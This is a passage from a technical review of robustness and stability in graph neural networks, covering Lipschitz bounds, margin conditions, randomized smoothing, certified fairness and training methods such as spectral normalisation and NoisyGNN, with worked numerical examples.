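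On Cora without noise, the GCN reached 79.2% accuracy and the simplest version of GCORN 78.8%. Noise with s = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 10.8 points for the GCN and 1.7 points for GCORN, so GCORN was more robust with little loss of accuracy on clean data. These drops are lower bounds on the instability scores. More exact orthonormalisation raised GCORN's accuracy under noise to 78.6%, but increased its training time from 4.8 to 10.9 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the GCN.

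Cora has 1,433 attributes per paper, so noise with s = 0.5 has a length of about 19, several times that of a typical paper's word vector coded as zeros and ones. The results are therefore good evidence that orthonormal weights help against heavy noise, but much weaker evidence that they help against small noise such as rounding errors.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimated V directly, by drawing 100 noise tables for each graph and counting how often the output moved by more than τ. GCORN had the lowest vulnerability on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv. GCORN and the other methods had nearly identical vulnerability when labeling whole graphs, but GCORN was still more accurate under noise than the GCN (71.7% against 66.7% on a set of protein graphs). Measuring output movement can therefore miss differences that affect the predicted labels. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*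 restates this work and adds RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained model's predictions without retraining, on the assumption that similar graphs should receive similar predictions.

### Attention layers

In a graph attention network, noise changes both the values in the average and the weights on them. In the basic form that Dasoulas and colleagues analyse, a node with neighbour vectors x_1, …, x_n receives

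output = Σ p_i x_i, with p_i = exp(q·x_i) / Σ exp(q·x_j)

where q is a learned vector and q·x_i is the score of neighbour i.

This layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Suppose a node has two neighbours with attributes (0, 100) and (0, −100), and each neighbour's score is its first attribute. Both weights are ½, so the output is (0, 0). If the first neighbour's first attribute rises by 0.1, the weights become 0.525 and 0.475, and the second entry of the output rises to 5.0, fifty times the change in the input. With values of 1,000 and −1,000, it would rise to 50. The ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit as the attributes grow, but it is bounded if the attributes are confined to a fixed range such as 0 to 1.

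Dasoulas and colleagues derive a local bound that separates the two effects of noise:

‖J‖ ≤ √(Σ p_i²) + √2 × ‖q‖ × (length of the longest neighbour vector)

The first term comes from noise in the values and has the same range as before, from 1/√n to 1. The second term comes from noise in the weights and can grow without limit.

To address this, LipschitzNorm divides each score by ‖q‖ times the length of the longest neighbour vector, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1. In the example above, the same change of 0.1 then moves the output by 0.05 instead of 5.0. For one node with n neighbours, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most e/√n + √8, which is 3.24 for 44 neighbours. Over ten layers, this bound multiplies to more than 100,000, so the guarantee is of little use for deep networks.

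The normalisation also limits how selective attention can be. No neighbour's weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another's. A node with 44 neighbours can therefore give any one of them at most 15% of the total weight, so the layer can no longer put nearly all the weight on one neighbour.

Dasoulas and colleagues introduced LipschitzNorm to make deep attention networks trainable. Without it, gradients in a 20-layer network on Cora reached about 10⁸ during training. With 30 layers, LipschitzNorm raised accuracy from 29.5% to 69.3% on Cora and from 28.2% to 67.2% on PubMed. In another test, they deleted the attributes of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further. On Cora, the best network with LipschitzNorm then had 11 layers and reached 75.3% accuracy, while the best network without it had four layers and reached 65.3%. None of these experiments adds small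 noise to the attributes at test time, so they don't show whether LipschitzNorm reduces flips.

### Lower bounds that keep representations apart

The conditions so far limit only how far outputs may move, so an encoder that gives every node the same representation satisfies them all. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, which makes it perfectly stable, but it is useless because no classifier could tell the nodes apart. Near-constant classifiers can also arise in practice, as a later section shows.

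A Lipschitz constant can be small simply because of how the representations are scaled. Dividing all representations by 100 reduces the constant by a factor of 100, but a classifier with weights 100 times as large then makes the same predictions, and noise flips the same labels.

A lower bound excludes the constant encoder. Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, combine it with an upper bound in the condition

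c × d(x, y)^α ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C × d(x, y)^β

for all inputs x and y, where d is the distance between inputs and c and C are positive. This is a two-sided Hölder condition. With α = β = 1, f is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. The ratio C/c does not change when one rescales the representations, so it is a fairer basis for comparing encoders than C alone.

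An exponent α above 1 allows small differences to shrink drastically. Davidson and Dym illustrate this with two neighbourhoods, one with the values −ε and ε and the other with −2ε and 2ε. A typical summing layer subtracts a threshold b from each value, applies ReLU and adds the results. The two sums are equal if b lies above all four values, because both are 0, and also if b lies below all four, because the positive and negative values cancel. Only a threshold between −2ε and 2ε can separate the neighbourhoods. With ε = 0.01, a random threshold between −1 and 1 falls in that range 2% of the time.

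Since a single set of weights may fail on some pair of inputs, Davidson and Dym average over the random weights with which training starts. Their results for the exponent α, using squared distances in this average, are:

| How the layer combines neighbours | One neighbourhood with up to n values | Network with K layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then sum | 3/2 | at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 | at least 3 |
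| Smooth activation, then sum | at least n | at least 2^(K + 1) | at least 16 |
| Sort, then weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from constant factors, an exponent of 3 allows a difference of 0.01 between two graphs to shrink to 10⁻⁶. An exponent of 16 allows it to shrink to 10⁻³², which is far too small to detect next to values around 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. SortMPNN avoids this loss. It projects each neighbour's vector onto a line, sorts the resulting numbers and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list.

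Davidson and Dym tested the theory on pairs of trees built from the ±ε example. GCN, GIN and GAT all classified them with 50% accuracy, which is chance level, while SortMPNN reached 100%. The advantage was small on ordinary data. On Mutag, a set of molecules, SortMPNN reached 91.0% and GIN 89.4%, with standard deviations of about 6 points. The averages over starting weights do not guarantee anything about a trained network. Davidson and Dym conjecture that training has difficulty repairing poor initial separation, and the tree experiment supports this.

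Later work seeks two-sided bounds without such an average. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) presents FSW-GNN, a message-passing network that is bi-Lipschitz for suitable distances between graphs. In two tests that require information to travel up to 15 steps, its accuracy stayed at 100% for every number of steps.

Two-sided bounds are not always possible. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) proves that a class of message-passing models for points in space cannot satisfy the lower bound for one natural distance between arrangements of points. The outputs of these models change at most in proportion to changes in the pairwise distances between points, which can be much smaller than the movement of the points themselves. For example, if three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1 and the middle one moves 0.01 perpendicular to the line, its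 distance to each of the others changes by only 0.00005.

These results compare whole graphs or arrangements of points, which may differ in both connections and attributes. The instability test uses a simpler setting in which the edges are fixed. Davidson and Dym mention a 2023 network by Xu and colleagues that is bi-Lipschitz for a fixed graph, but only if each node has a single attribute.

A lower bound on all differences would also conflict with two aims of a method like NIFTY. A bi-Lipschitz encoder must keep two records that differ only in gender at least c apart, which rules out counterfactual fairness. The bound would also forbid the averaging that lets a GCN remove noise. Requiring separation only between nodes with different labels would avoid the conflict with noise removal, and also the conflict with fairness if no two records with different labels differ only in gender. But unlike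 the instability score, this condition depends on the true labels, so a bank could not check it for new clients.

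## From a stable representation to an unchanged prediction

Even a tiny change in a node's representation can flip its predicted label if the node is close to the classifier's dividing line, so a bound on that change does not by itself guarantee that the label stays the same. A guarantee has to compare the largest possible change with the node's margin, the distance between its score and the dividing line.

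### The margin condition

With two classes, the classifier computes a score w·h + b from the representation h and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. When h moves by a distance r, the score moves by at most ‖w‖ × r. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, then r is at most L × ‖noise‖, so the label cannot change as long as

margin > ‖w‖ × L × ‖noise‖

Suppose ‖w‖ = 2, L = 1 and the noise has length 0.3. The score then moves by at most 0.6, so the prediction for a client with a margin of 1 cannot change. The prediction for a client with a margin of 0.2 may flip, but only if enough of the noise pushes the score towards the line. Multiplying w and b by 10 makes every margin ten times as large, but it doesn't make any prediction more robust, because ‖w‖ and therefore the largest possible change in the score also grow tenfold.

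It is best to measure the margin before the sigmoid. If ‖w‖ × L = 1, the prediction for a client with a score of 4 cannot change under any noise shorter than 4. After the sigmoid, the same client's probability is 0.48 from the dividing line, and because the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, the guarantee only covers noise up to a length of 1.93.

With several classes, each class i has its own weight vector w_i and score F_i. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a condition that has to hold for the predicted class y against every other class i:

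F_y − F_i > ‖w_y − w_i‖ × L × ‖noise‖

The difference between two scores is itself a score with weight vector w_y − w_i, so the two-class argument applies to each pair.

Noise can sometimes change the prediction to a lower-scoring class more easily than to the runner-up. Suppose L = 1 and the predicted class leads class B by 1.0 and class C by 1.5. If the weight differences have lengths 0.5 for B and 3 for C, noise needs a length of 2 to change the prediction to B but only 0.5 to change it to C. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) therefore divides each difference in scores by its own Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result.

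Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a simpler version, which requires the lead over the runner-up to exceed √2 × L_F × ‖noise‖, where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 arises because lowering one score and raising another by the same amount a narrows the gap by 2a, while the list moves only √2 × a. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extend this condition to other norms. If the noise and the change in scores are both measured by the largest change in any entry, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

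The condition does not depend on the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that a client whom the model confidently misclassifies therefore receives a certificate that the prediction will stay wrong, so they recommend reporting the share of cases that are both correctly classified and certified.

### Minimal-shift flips

In *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026) define a minimal-shift flip as a change in the predicted label after a small change in the input that moves the representation only slightly. No Lipschitz bound on the encoder rules out such a flip.

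To estimate how much change a prediction can tolerate, they use

radius ≈ margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖

which is exact for a linear score. The radius shrank during training, while training accuracy kept rising and test accuracy peaked and then fell. A shrinking radius can accompany growing margins if the gradient grows faster. The timing fits the explanation that Qiu and colleagues offer, in which the small radius causes errors on new graphs, but it does not establish the cause.

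Because computing the radius takes a lot of computation, they replace it with an energy score, −ln Σ exp(F_i), and state a theorem that energy falls as the radius grows. This cannot hold without further assumptions, because adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves every margin, radius and label the same. Their training method, which uses this energy, gave the best results in 12 of 13 test settings. Those tests measured performance on whole graphs from a different distribution, so they provide no direct evidence about whether attribute noise flips predictions.

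### The exact flip probability for a linear model

For a linear score under normal noise, the flip probability calculated earlier for a single client has the general form

Φ(−margin / standard deviation of the score)

Suppose the noise gives the scores of two nodes a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted label of a node with a margin of 1 changes with probability Φ(−2), or about 2%, and that of a node with a margin of 0.2 changes with probability Φ(−0.4), or about 34%. The second label is about 15 times as likely to change, even though the two representations are equally noisy.

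Averaging these probabilities gives the expected instability score:

100 × (1/n) × Σ Φ(−m_v / t_v)

Here m_v is the margin of test node v, and t_v is the standard deviation of its score. A test set of only these two nodes would have an expected score of 18%. The formula holds even if neighbouring nodes tend to flip together, because dependence affects the spread of the test set's score but not its average.

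Nodes more than about three standard deviations from the line contribute almost nothing, so the score depends mainly on how many nodes lie closer than that. Suppose 20% of the nodes have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rest have larger margins, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every score. The expected instability score is then 0.8%. If 60% of the nodes had margins between 0 and 1, it would be 2.4% with the same encoder constant and noise.

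Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula in reverse to calculate distance from the error rate. If noise with standard deviation s on every input value causes errors with probability μ, a linear model's dividing line is −s × Φ⁻¹(μ) from the noise-free input. For μ = 1% and s = 0.1, this distance is 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 input values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a change more than 20 times shorter can cause an error.

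Ford and colleagues tested this relationship on neural networks for images. For most test images, the nearest error a search could find was about as far away as the linear formula predicted. The largest deviation occurred in a network trained against adversarial attacks, where errors were further away than predicted. The formula may therefore be a useful approximation for graph networks too, but one should check it by comparing the flips it predicts with those observed.

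### How loose the worst-case bounds are

This example uses a graph like German credit, with 1,000 nodes, 27 attributes and exactly 44 neighbours per node. A single GCN layer without an activation function averages each node's attributes with those of its neighbours, and a weight vector with Euclidean norm 1 turns the average into a score. Each attribute of each node receives independent normal noise with standard deviation s.

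| | In multiples of s | For s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in one node's score | 1/√45 = 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Neighbourhood bound at typical noise length | √27 = 5.2 | 0.52 |
| Whole-graph bound at typical noise length | √27,000 = 164 | 16.4 |

The neighbourhood bound is 35 times the typical change. The score would move by the full 5.2s only if the noise on all 45 clients pointed along the weight vector.

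The whole-graph bound is looser still, because applying it to one client means assuming that none of the other 999 scores changes. Even an attacker who concentrated noise of length 164s on the 45 clients that affect the score could move it by only 24.5s.

As a result, the bounds fail to certify many predictions that random noise almost never changes. With s = 0.1, the prediction for a client with a margin of 0.06 changes in about 3 of 100,000 draws, but the neighbourhood bound requires a margin of 0.52. The whole-graph bound requires a margin of 16.4, which hardly any client could have, because a typical client's vector of standardised attributes is only about 5.2 long.

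A Lipschitz constant is much more useful for random noise if we accept a small probability of failure. Under normal noise, a score with constant C falls more than a below its average with probability at most exp(−a²/(2C²s²)), and the same bound holds for a rise. The whole-graph constant here is 1, so the score falls by more than 3s with probability at most 1.1%. At s = 0.1, this requires a margin of 0.3 instead of 16.4. For a nonlinear network, the margin must be computed from the average score under noise, which can differ from the clean score and has to be estimated.

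The usual bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so it is looser for deeper networks. For an image classifier without regularisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this product was 39.9 times the network's global Lipschitz constant. Using a local constant instead of the global one would have tightened the bound by only a further factor of 1.13. The estimate of 39.9 may be too high, because they approximated the global constant by the largest gradient they found.

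*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (Gany, Landrier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for such bounds. A network's possible outputs lie in a limited region, so no change can move an output further than the region's diameter. The paper calls a stability bound informative if it is smaller than a simple bound on this diameter. Its analysis covers added or deleted edges with the attributes fixed.

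For a GIN with K layers that gives a node's own vector a weight of 1, they find that the bound is informative exactly when

δ < 2 × (1 + largest number of neighbours) / K

where δ is the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix. On Cora, where one paper has 168 neighbours, the stability bound was at most 31% of the diameter bound at up to eight layers. On the MUTAG molecules, in which no atom has more than three neighbours, it exceeded the diameter bound at eight layers for every type of edge deletion they tried. For a basic attention network, their bound is never informative, because it assumes the largest possible change in attention wherever a neighbourhood changes, however little attention the affected neighbours receive.

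The result on Cora is less impressive than it looks, because the 168 neighbours also make the diameter bound enormous. Gany and colleagues caution that an informative bound is not necessarily tight. For attribute noise and labels, comparing the bound with the nodes' margins is a stricter test. In the German credit example with s = 0.1, the whole-graph bound fails this test for practically every client, while the neighbourhood bound passes for clients with margins above 0.52.

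### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without requiring the network's Lipschitz constant. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and add normal noise to many copies of the input. They let f label each copy and return the most common label. The voting classifier g is the idealised version of this procedure with unlimited copies. If there are two classes and f gives the winning label with probability p, then g's label cannot change under any change to the input shorter than

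R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, p = 97.7% gives R = 2s. With several classes, the certified radius is (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes.

To prove the two-class formula, Cohen and colleagues find the least favourable f that still gives the winning label with probability p. When the input moves by a distance d, the least favourable f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. The probability of the winning label then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

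The formula is the margin condition in another form. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s for any f. Φ⁻¹(p) equals 0 when the vote is evenly split, so it serves as the margin. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks against graph networks, likewise notes that the smoothed classifier changes slowly whatever the original classifier is.

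In practice, one has to estimate p from a limited number of copies and use a lower confidence limit. If all copies agree, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 1.5s with 100 copies, 2.5s with 1,000 and 3.8s with 100,000. If the vote is too close, the procedure returns no label.

Larger noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy with s = 0.25, and 49% of the images were both classified correctly and certified within a radius of 0.5. With s = 1, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of the images were classified correctly and certified within a radius of 3. *AuditVotes* (2025) reports that high noise also reduces accuracy when the method is applied to graph networks.

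For a graph, R limits the total length of the change across all attributes that can affect the node. In the German credit example, the smoothing noise on the 45 relevant clients has a typical length of 34.9s, about nine times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. The certificate therefore doesn't cover another random draw at the same noise level, but it would cover nearly all draws with a standard deviation of s/10.

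The certificate also applies to g, not to f. Suppose f labels a client "bad" if one attribute lies within 0.01 of its present value and "good" otherwise. With s = 0.1, about 92% of the noisy copies receive the label "good", so g predicts "good" with a certified radius of 0.14. But f labels the clean record "bad", and noise flips that label in about 92% of draws. For a linear f with two classes, f and g always agree, and R is the exact distance to the dividing line.

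A bank that wants to keep using f can estimate its flip probabilities directly. If a client's label stays the same in 1,000 independent noise draws, its flip probability is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. With 250 clients, the bound must rise to 0.85% to hold for all unchanged labels at once with 95% confidence. These bounds apply only to the kind of random noise tested, which is also the kind the instability score measures.

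### ELEGANT and certified fairness

*Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to the three NIFTY graphs. Its method, ELEGANT, certifies that bias in the predictions for a whole test set stays below a chosen threshold. One of the paper's measures of bias is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share who receive the favourable prediction.

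ELEGANT works with an already trained network. It adds Gaussian noise to the attributes of a small set of nodes that an attacker might alter, and randomly adds or removes their edges. For each noisy graph, it checks whether the bias is below the threshold. This yes-or-no result replaces the label in Cohen and colleagues' formula, which then gives a certified radius for attribute changes. A separate calculation covers edge changes.

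The results below give bias in percentage points. The last column is the share of sampled test sets for which certification succeeded.

| Graph and network | Accuracy without / with ELEGANT | Bias without / with ELEGANT | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, GCN | 59.6% / 58.2% | 37.4 / 3.5 | 96.3% |
| German credit, GraphSAGE | 67.3% / 71.0% | 50.6 / 16.3 | 98.7% |
| Recidivism, GCN | 90.5% / 89.6% | 10.1 / 9.6 | 96.0% |
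| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 89.8% / 89.9% | 9.4 / 6.4 | 94.3% |
| Credit defaulter, GCN | 65.8% / 65.2% | 11.1 / 7.3 | 92.7% |
| Credit defaulter, GraphSAGE | 75.9% / 73.4% | 13.0 / 8.9 | 94.3% |

The certified limit on bias is much higher than the measured bias. When choosing noise levels, Dong and colleagues set the threshold 25% above the bias of the unmodified network, which for the GCN on German credit would be about 47 points. ELEGANT also returns the least biased set of predictions among the noisy versions that pass its check, and they suggest that both this selection and the noise reduce the measured bias.

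The statistical confidence is also low. The experiments used 150 draws of attribute noise and a 70% confidence level, chosen to make trends clearer with limited computation. If all 150 draws agree, the standard formula gives a radius of 2.4s at this level but only 1.7s at 99.9%. Only 5% of the nodes in German credit and 1% in the other graphs were open to attack, so the certificates do not cover noise on every node.

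A fairness certificate also does not guarantee that individual labels stay the same, because opposite flips within a group cancel out in the gap between groups, as they can in accuracy. ELEGANT's certification rates therefore cannot replace an instability score.

### Recent certificates for attribute changes

Certification for graph networks often concerns changes other than attribute noise. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), for example, covers altered labels and edges in the training data. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, certificates based on random noise still cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest changes.

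*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) allows every node attribute to change by up to ε and computes a set that contains all the scores the network could then produce. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout this set, no such change can alter the label. Unlike smoothing, this method certifies the original network and involves no sampling error. The experiments include two standard sets of protein graphs, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, on which the network labels whole graphs.

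Such a certificate can cover random noise if ε is large enough. In the German credit example, ε = 5s would include about 99.9% of noise draws on the 1,215 attributes that affect one client. But the worst change within those limits can move the score by up to 26s, while random noise typically moves it by 0.15s. So even an exact verifier would fail to certify many clients whose labels random noise almost never flips.

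## Training methods that make an encoder more stable

A certificate gives a level of noise that a trained network's predictions can withstand. Training methods try to produce a network whose output changes less under noise, by limiting the weights or by adding noise during training, and NIFTY does both.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that the norm becomes 1. Computing the norm exactly at every training step would be slow for large matrices, so implementations estimate it by power iteration. This starts with any vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

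u = Wv / ‖Wv‖

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

The estimate is the length of Wᵀu before the division. Each round, the components of v along the directions that W stretches most grow fastest, so v gradually turns towards the direction of greatest stretch.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) from the first section has a spectral norm of 6.708. Starting from v = (1, 0), two rounds give:

1. Wv = (3, 4) has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀu = (5, 4) has length 6.403, so v = (0.781, 0.625).
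2. Wv = (2.343, 6.247) has length 6.672, so u = (0.351, 0.936). Then Wᵀu = (4.799, 4.682) has length 6.704, so v = (0.716, 0.698).

The second estimate is within 0.1% of the true norm. Estimates of this kind never exceed the true value, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. In this example, that norm would be 1.048 after one round and 1.0006 after two.

The PyTorch function for spectral normalisation, reproduced in Caffe2's *Python API*, runs one round per step by default. It stores the vectors between steps, and because the weights change little each step, the estimate usually improves as training continues. Each round takes two matrix-vector multiplications. NIFTY's encoder on German credit has 27 input attributes and 16 outputs, so the matrix has only 432 entries, however many clients the graph contains.

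NIFTY normalises W_a in every layer but leaves W_n and the classifier unchanged. This rule fits GraphSAGE, which has two separate matrices in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.sage_conv*. A GCN has only one shared matrix, and Agarwal and colleagues do not explain how to apply the rule to it. The natural choice is to normalise that matrix. A one-layer GCN encoder would then have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for noise on the whole graph, including the neighbours' noise that NIFTY's theorem omits.

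With the normalisation, the model can still make almost any set of predictions it could make without it. If training shrinks W_n and any constant terms in the layer by the same factor as W_a, larger classifier weights can compensate for the smaller representations, so that noise flips the same labels as before.

Any gain in stability must therefore come from how normalisation changes training. A gain is possible because training may never reach the larger classifier weights, and weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, discourages them. In an ablation on Recidivism, normalisation without NIFTY's training objective lowered a GCN's instability score from 22.0% to 13.7%.

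### NIFTY's training objective

The second part of NIFTY needs a graph, the labels of the training nodes and the name of the sensitive attribute. It produces a trained encoder and classifier. Each pass through the data has these steps:

1. Normalise W_a in every layer.
2. Make a noisy copy of the graph. Each attribute except the sensitive one receives normal noise with probability 0.1, and each edge disappears with probability 0.001.
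3. Make a counterfactual copy, in which every node has the opposite value of the sensitive attribute.
4. Encode the original graph and the copies with the same encoder.
5. Compute the loss and update the weights.

On the German credit dataset, the noisy copy changes an average of 2.6 of each client's 26 non-sensitive attributes and removes about 22 of the 22,242 edges.

The loss has two parts. L_c is the usual classification loss on the training nodes, and L_s measures how far the representations of the original nodes differ from those of their altered counterparts:

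L_s = average over u of ½ × [D(t(z_u), sg(z̃_u)) + D(t(z̃_u), sg(z_u))]

Here z_u is the representation of node u, and z̃_u is the representation of its altered counterpart. D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The predictor t is a single linear layer trained to predict one representation from the other. The marker sg (stop-gradient) makes training treat the marked representation as a constant, so each term adjusts only the other one. Image models that learn without labels use the same technique to help prevent the encoder from giving every input the same representation.

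The total loss is

(1 − λ) × L_c + λ × L_s

with λ = 0.6 in all of NIFTY's main experiments, so the similarity loss has 1.5 times the weight of the classification loss. With λ = 1 the labels would play no part in training, and an encoder that gave every node the same nonzero vector would achieve the lowest possible loss.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied λ for a GIN on German credit. They report near-perfect stability and fairness for λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with no loss of predictive ability, but they found that stronger regularisation made predictions worse. Their main experiments used λ = 0.6, just above this range.

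The formula for L_s compares the original with one altered copy, but the algorithm encodes two, one noisy and one counterfactual. The command in Agarwal and colleagues' repository sets two edge rates and two attribute rates, which suggests that training uses two altered copies with separate settings. Anyone reimplementing NIFTY from the paper alone would have to guess how to combine the two copies.

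Encoding three versions of the graph takes roughly three times as long as encoding one. The extra time matters little for a single layer with 16 outputs but more for a large network.

The objective L_s does not account for a representation's length or its distance from the classifier's dividing line. The cosine distance between (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) is zero because they differ only in length, but a classifier that adds the two entries and subtracts 2 gives them scores of −0.6 and 0.8, and therefore different labels. L_s also penalises a small change in direction equally for a client near the dividing line and for one far from it, although only the first client's label is likely to flip.

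It is also unclear whether NIFTY compares representations before or after the projection head, a small two-layer network that follows the encoder. Methods of this kind usually compare them after the head, but NIFTY's algorithm applies the classifier directly to the encoder's output. If NIFTY compares representations after the head, the head could remove the effect of noise without the encoder becoming more stable.

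### Random noise in the hidden layers

NoisyGNN adds random noise to the vectors inside the network instead of to the attributes. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) adds normally distributed noise with variance β to the output of a chosen layer in an ordinary GCN or GIN. The method restricts the noise to certain layers because earlier work found that noise at every layer can make a network generalise badly.

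Their theory measures how much a change in the attributes alters the probability distribution of the output, using the KL divergence. Two normal distributions with variance β in every direction and means a distance d apart have a divergence of d²/(2β). If the attributes change by ε, two GCN layers move the output by at most ‖W_2‖ × ‖W_1‖ × ε. Adding the noise after these layers therefore limits the divergence to

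γ = (‖W_2‖ × ‖W_1‖ × ε)² / (2β)

which is the bound that Ennadir and colleagues prove for a GCN. For a GIN, their bound also contains the norm of the adjacency matrix.

With norms of 1, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, γ is 0.125. By a standard inequality, the probability of any label can then change by at most √(γ/2), or 25 percentage points. The bound is much looser when every node receives noise. On German credit with s = 0.1, the whole noise table has a length of about 16.4, so γ is about 135, which is too large to give a useful limit on the probabilities.

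The theorem also requires the network to keep adding its own noise when it makes predictions. Ennadir and colleagues once describe the noise as part of training only, but their analysis includes it in both training and prediction. This noise makes the predicted labels random. If a client receives the label "good" with probability 90%, two runs on identical attributes disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An instability test therefore needs the same internal noise in both runs, as with GRAFair. A majority vote over many runs would reduce the disagreement but would take many times as long.

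The network can also learn weights large enough to make the noise negligible. If W_1 grows tenfold during training, the hidden-layer values do too, while the noise stays the same. The bound accounts for this because γ grows with the square of the norms, but NoisyGNN does nothing to keep the norms small.

Ennadir and colleagues tested random attribute noise on OGBN-Arxiv, a large citation graph. The table gives accuracy at two noise scales and under a gradient-based attack (PGD). GCN-k adds a measure of attribute similarity to message passing.

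| Method | Clean | Noise, scale 0.5 | Noise, scale 1 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-k | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| AirGNN | 61.9% | 59.0% | 51.9% | 55.7% |
| RobustGCN | 65.1% | 63.8% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| NoisyGNN with a GCN | 66.9% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 64.9% |

NoisyGNN had the highest accuracy in every column, but it was also the most accurate without noise. At a noise scale of 1, it lost 2.6 points, while RobustGCN lost 2.1. The table has no plain GCN, so it does not show how much the injected noise contributed. In the GCORN experiments, a plain GCN on the same graph was more than two points more accurate than NoisyGNN at both nominal noise levels. Differences in settings may explain this gap, but the comparison provides little evidence that the injected noise helped.

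Most of the other experiments concern attacks on edges, where the results varied. When PGD altered 5% of the edges in Cora, NoisyGNN with a GCN reached 76.6% accuracy, the best of five GCN defences. When another attack, Mettack, altered 10% of the edges in PubMed, NoisyGNN reached 73.3%, while GNNGuard, which removes suspicious edges, reached 84.1%. Adding NoisyGNN's noise to GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 69.5% to 72.4% under a stronger Mettack with a budget of 25%.

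The main advantage of NoisyGNN is that it requires little computation. On a graph with 30,000 nodes and 16 hidden values per node, it needs 480,000 random numbers per pass. The computation for GNN-SVD, a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix, grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

### Penalties on a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz penalty adds an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to the training loss:

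L_c + μ × bound

μ determines how much accuracy training gives up for a smaller bound. If the bound is the spectral norm of one matrix, power iteration also gives its gradient, uvᵀ, and the penalty acts only on the direction of greatest stretch. For the matrix in the earlier example, a step of size 0.1 against this gradient reduces the largest stretch factor from 6.71 to 6.61 and leaves the other at 2.24.

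In *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks*, Jia, Zou and colleagues (2023) provide a general scheme for estimating such bounds. They derive them for GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT and use them as training penalties. They report higher accuracy under random noise and consistent improvements when they combine the penalty with existing defences against attacks. Attention layers need extra care because, as shown earlier, their Lipschitz constant is finite only if the attributes stay within a fixed range.

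A penalty gives no guarantee in advance. Training can still produce a large Lipschitz constant if that reduces the classification loss enough, so the bound must be recomputed afterwards. Penalising only the encoder has the same weakness as NIFTY's normalisation, because the classifier's Lipschitz constant can grow as the encoder's shrinks.

*Promoting Fairness in GNNs* (2023) adds a Lipschitz penalty called JacoLip to Redress, an existing fairness method, and tracks training over time. In the first epochs, a GCN trained with both had steadier gradients than one trained with Redress alone, and its accuracy was about 20% higher in one setting and 40% higher in another. With SGC, a linear simplification of a GCN, early fairness improved while accuracy fell slightly. These differences come from the start of training, so they are evidence that the penalty can make optimisation steadier, but not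 that the trained network changes fewer predicted labels under noise.

### Limits on a filter's frequency response

A constraint can guarantee a limit that a penalty only encourages. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, apply one to networks built from graph filters. With one attribute per node, a filter computes

h_1 × x + h_2 × Sx + h_3 × S²x + …

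where x contains the values of all nodes, S is a symmetric matrix such as the adjacency matrix, and training chooses the K coefficients h_1, …, h_K. If a pattern of values is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue e, the filter multiplies it by

H(e) = h_1 + h_2 × e + h_3 × e² + …

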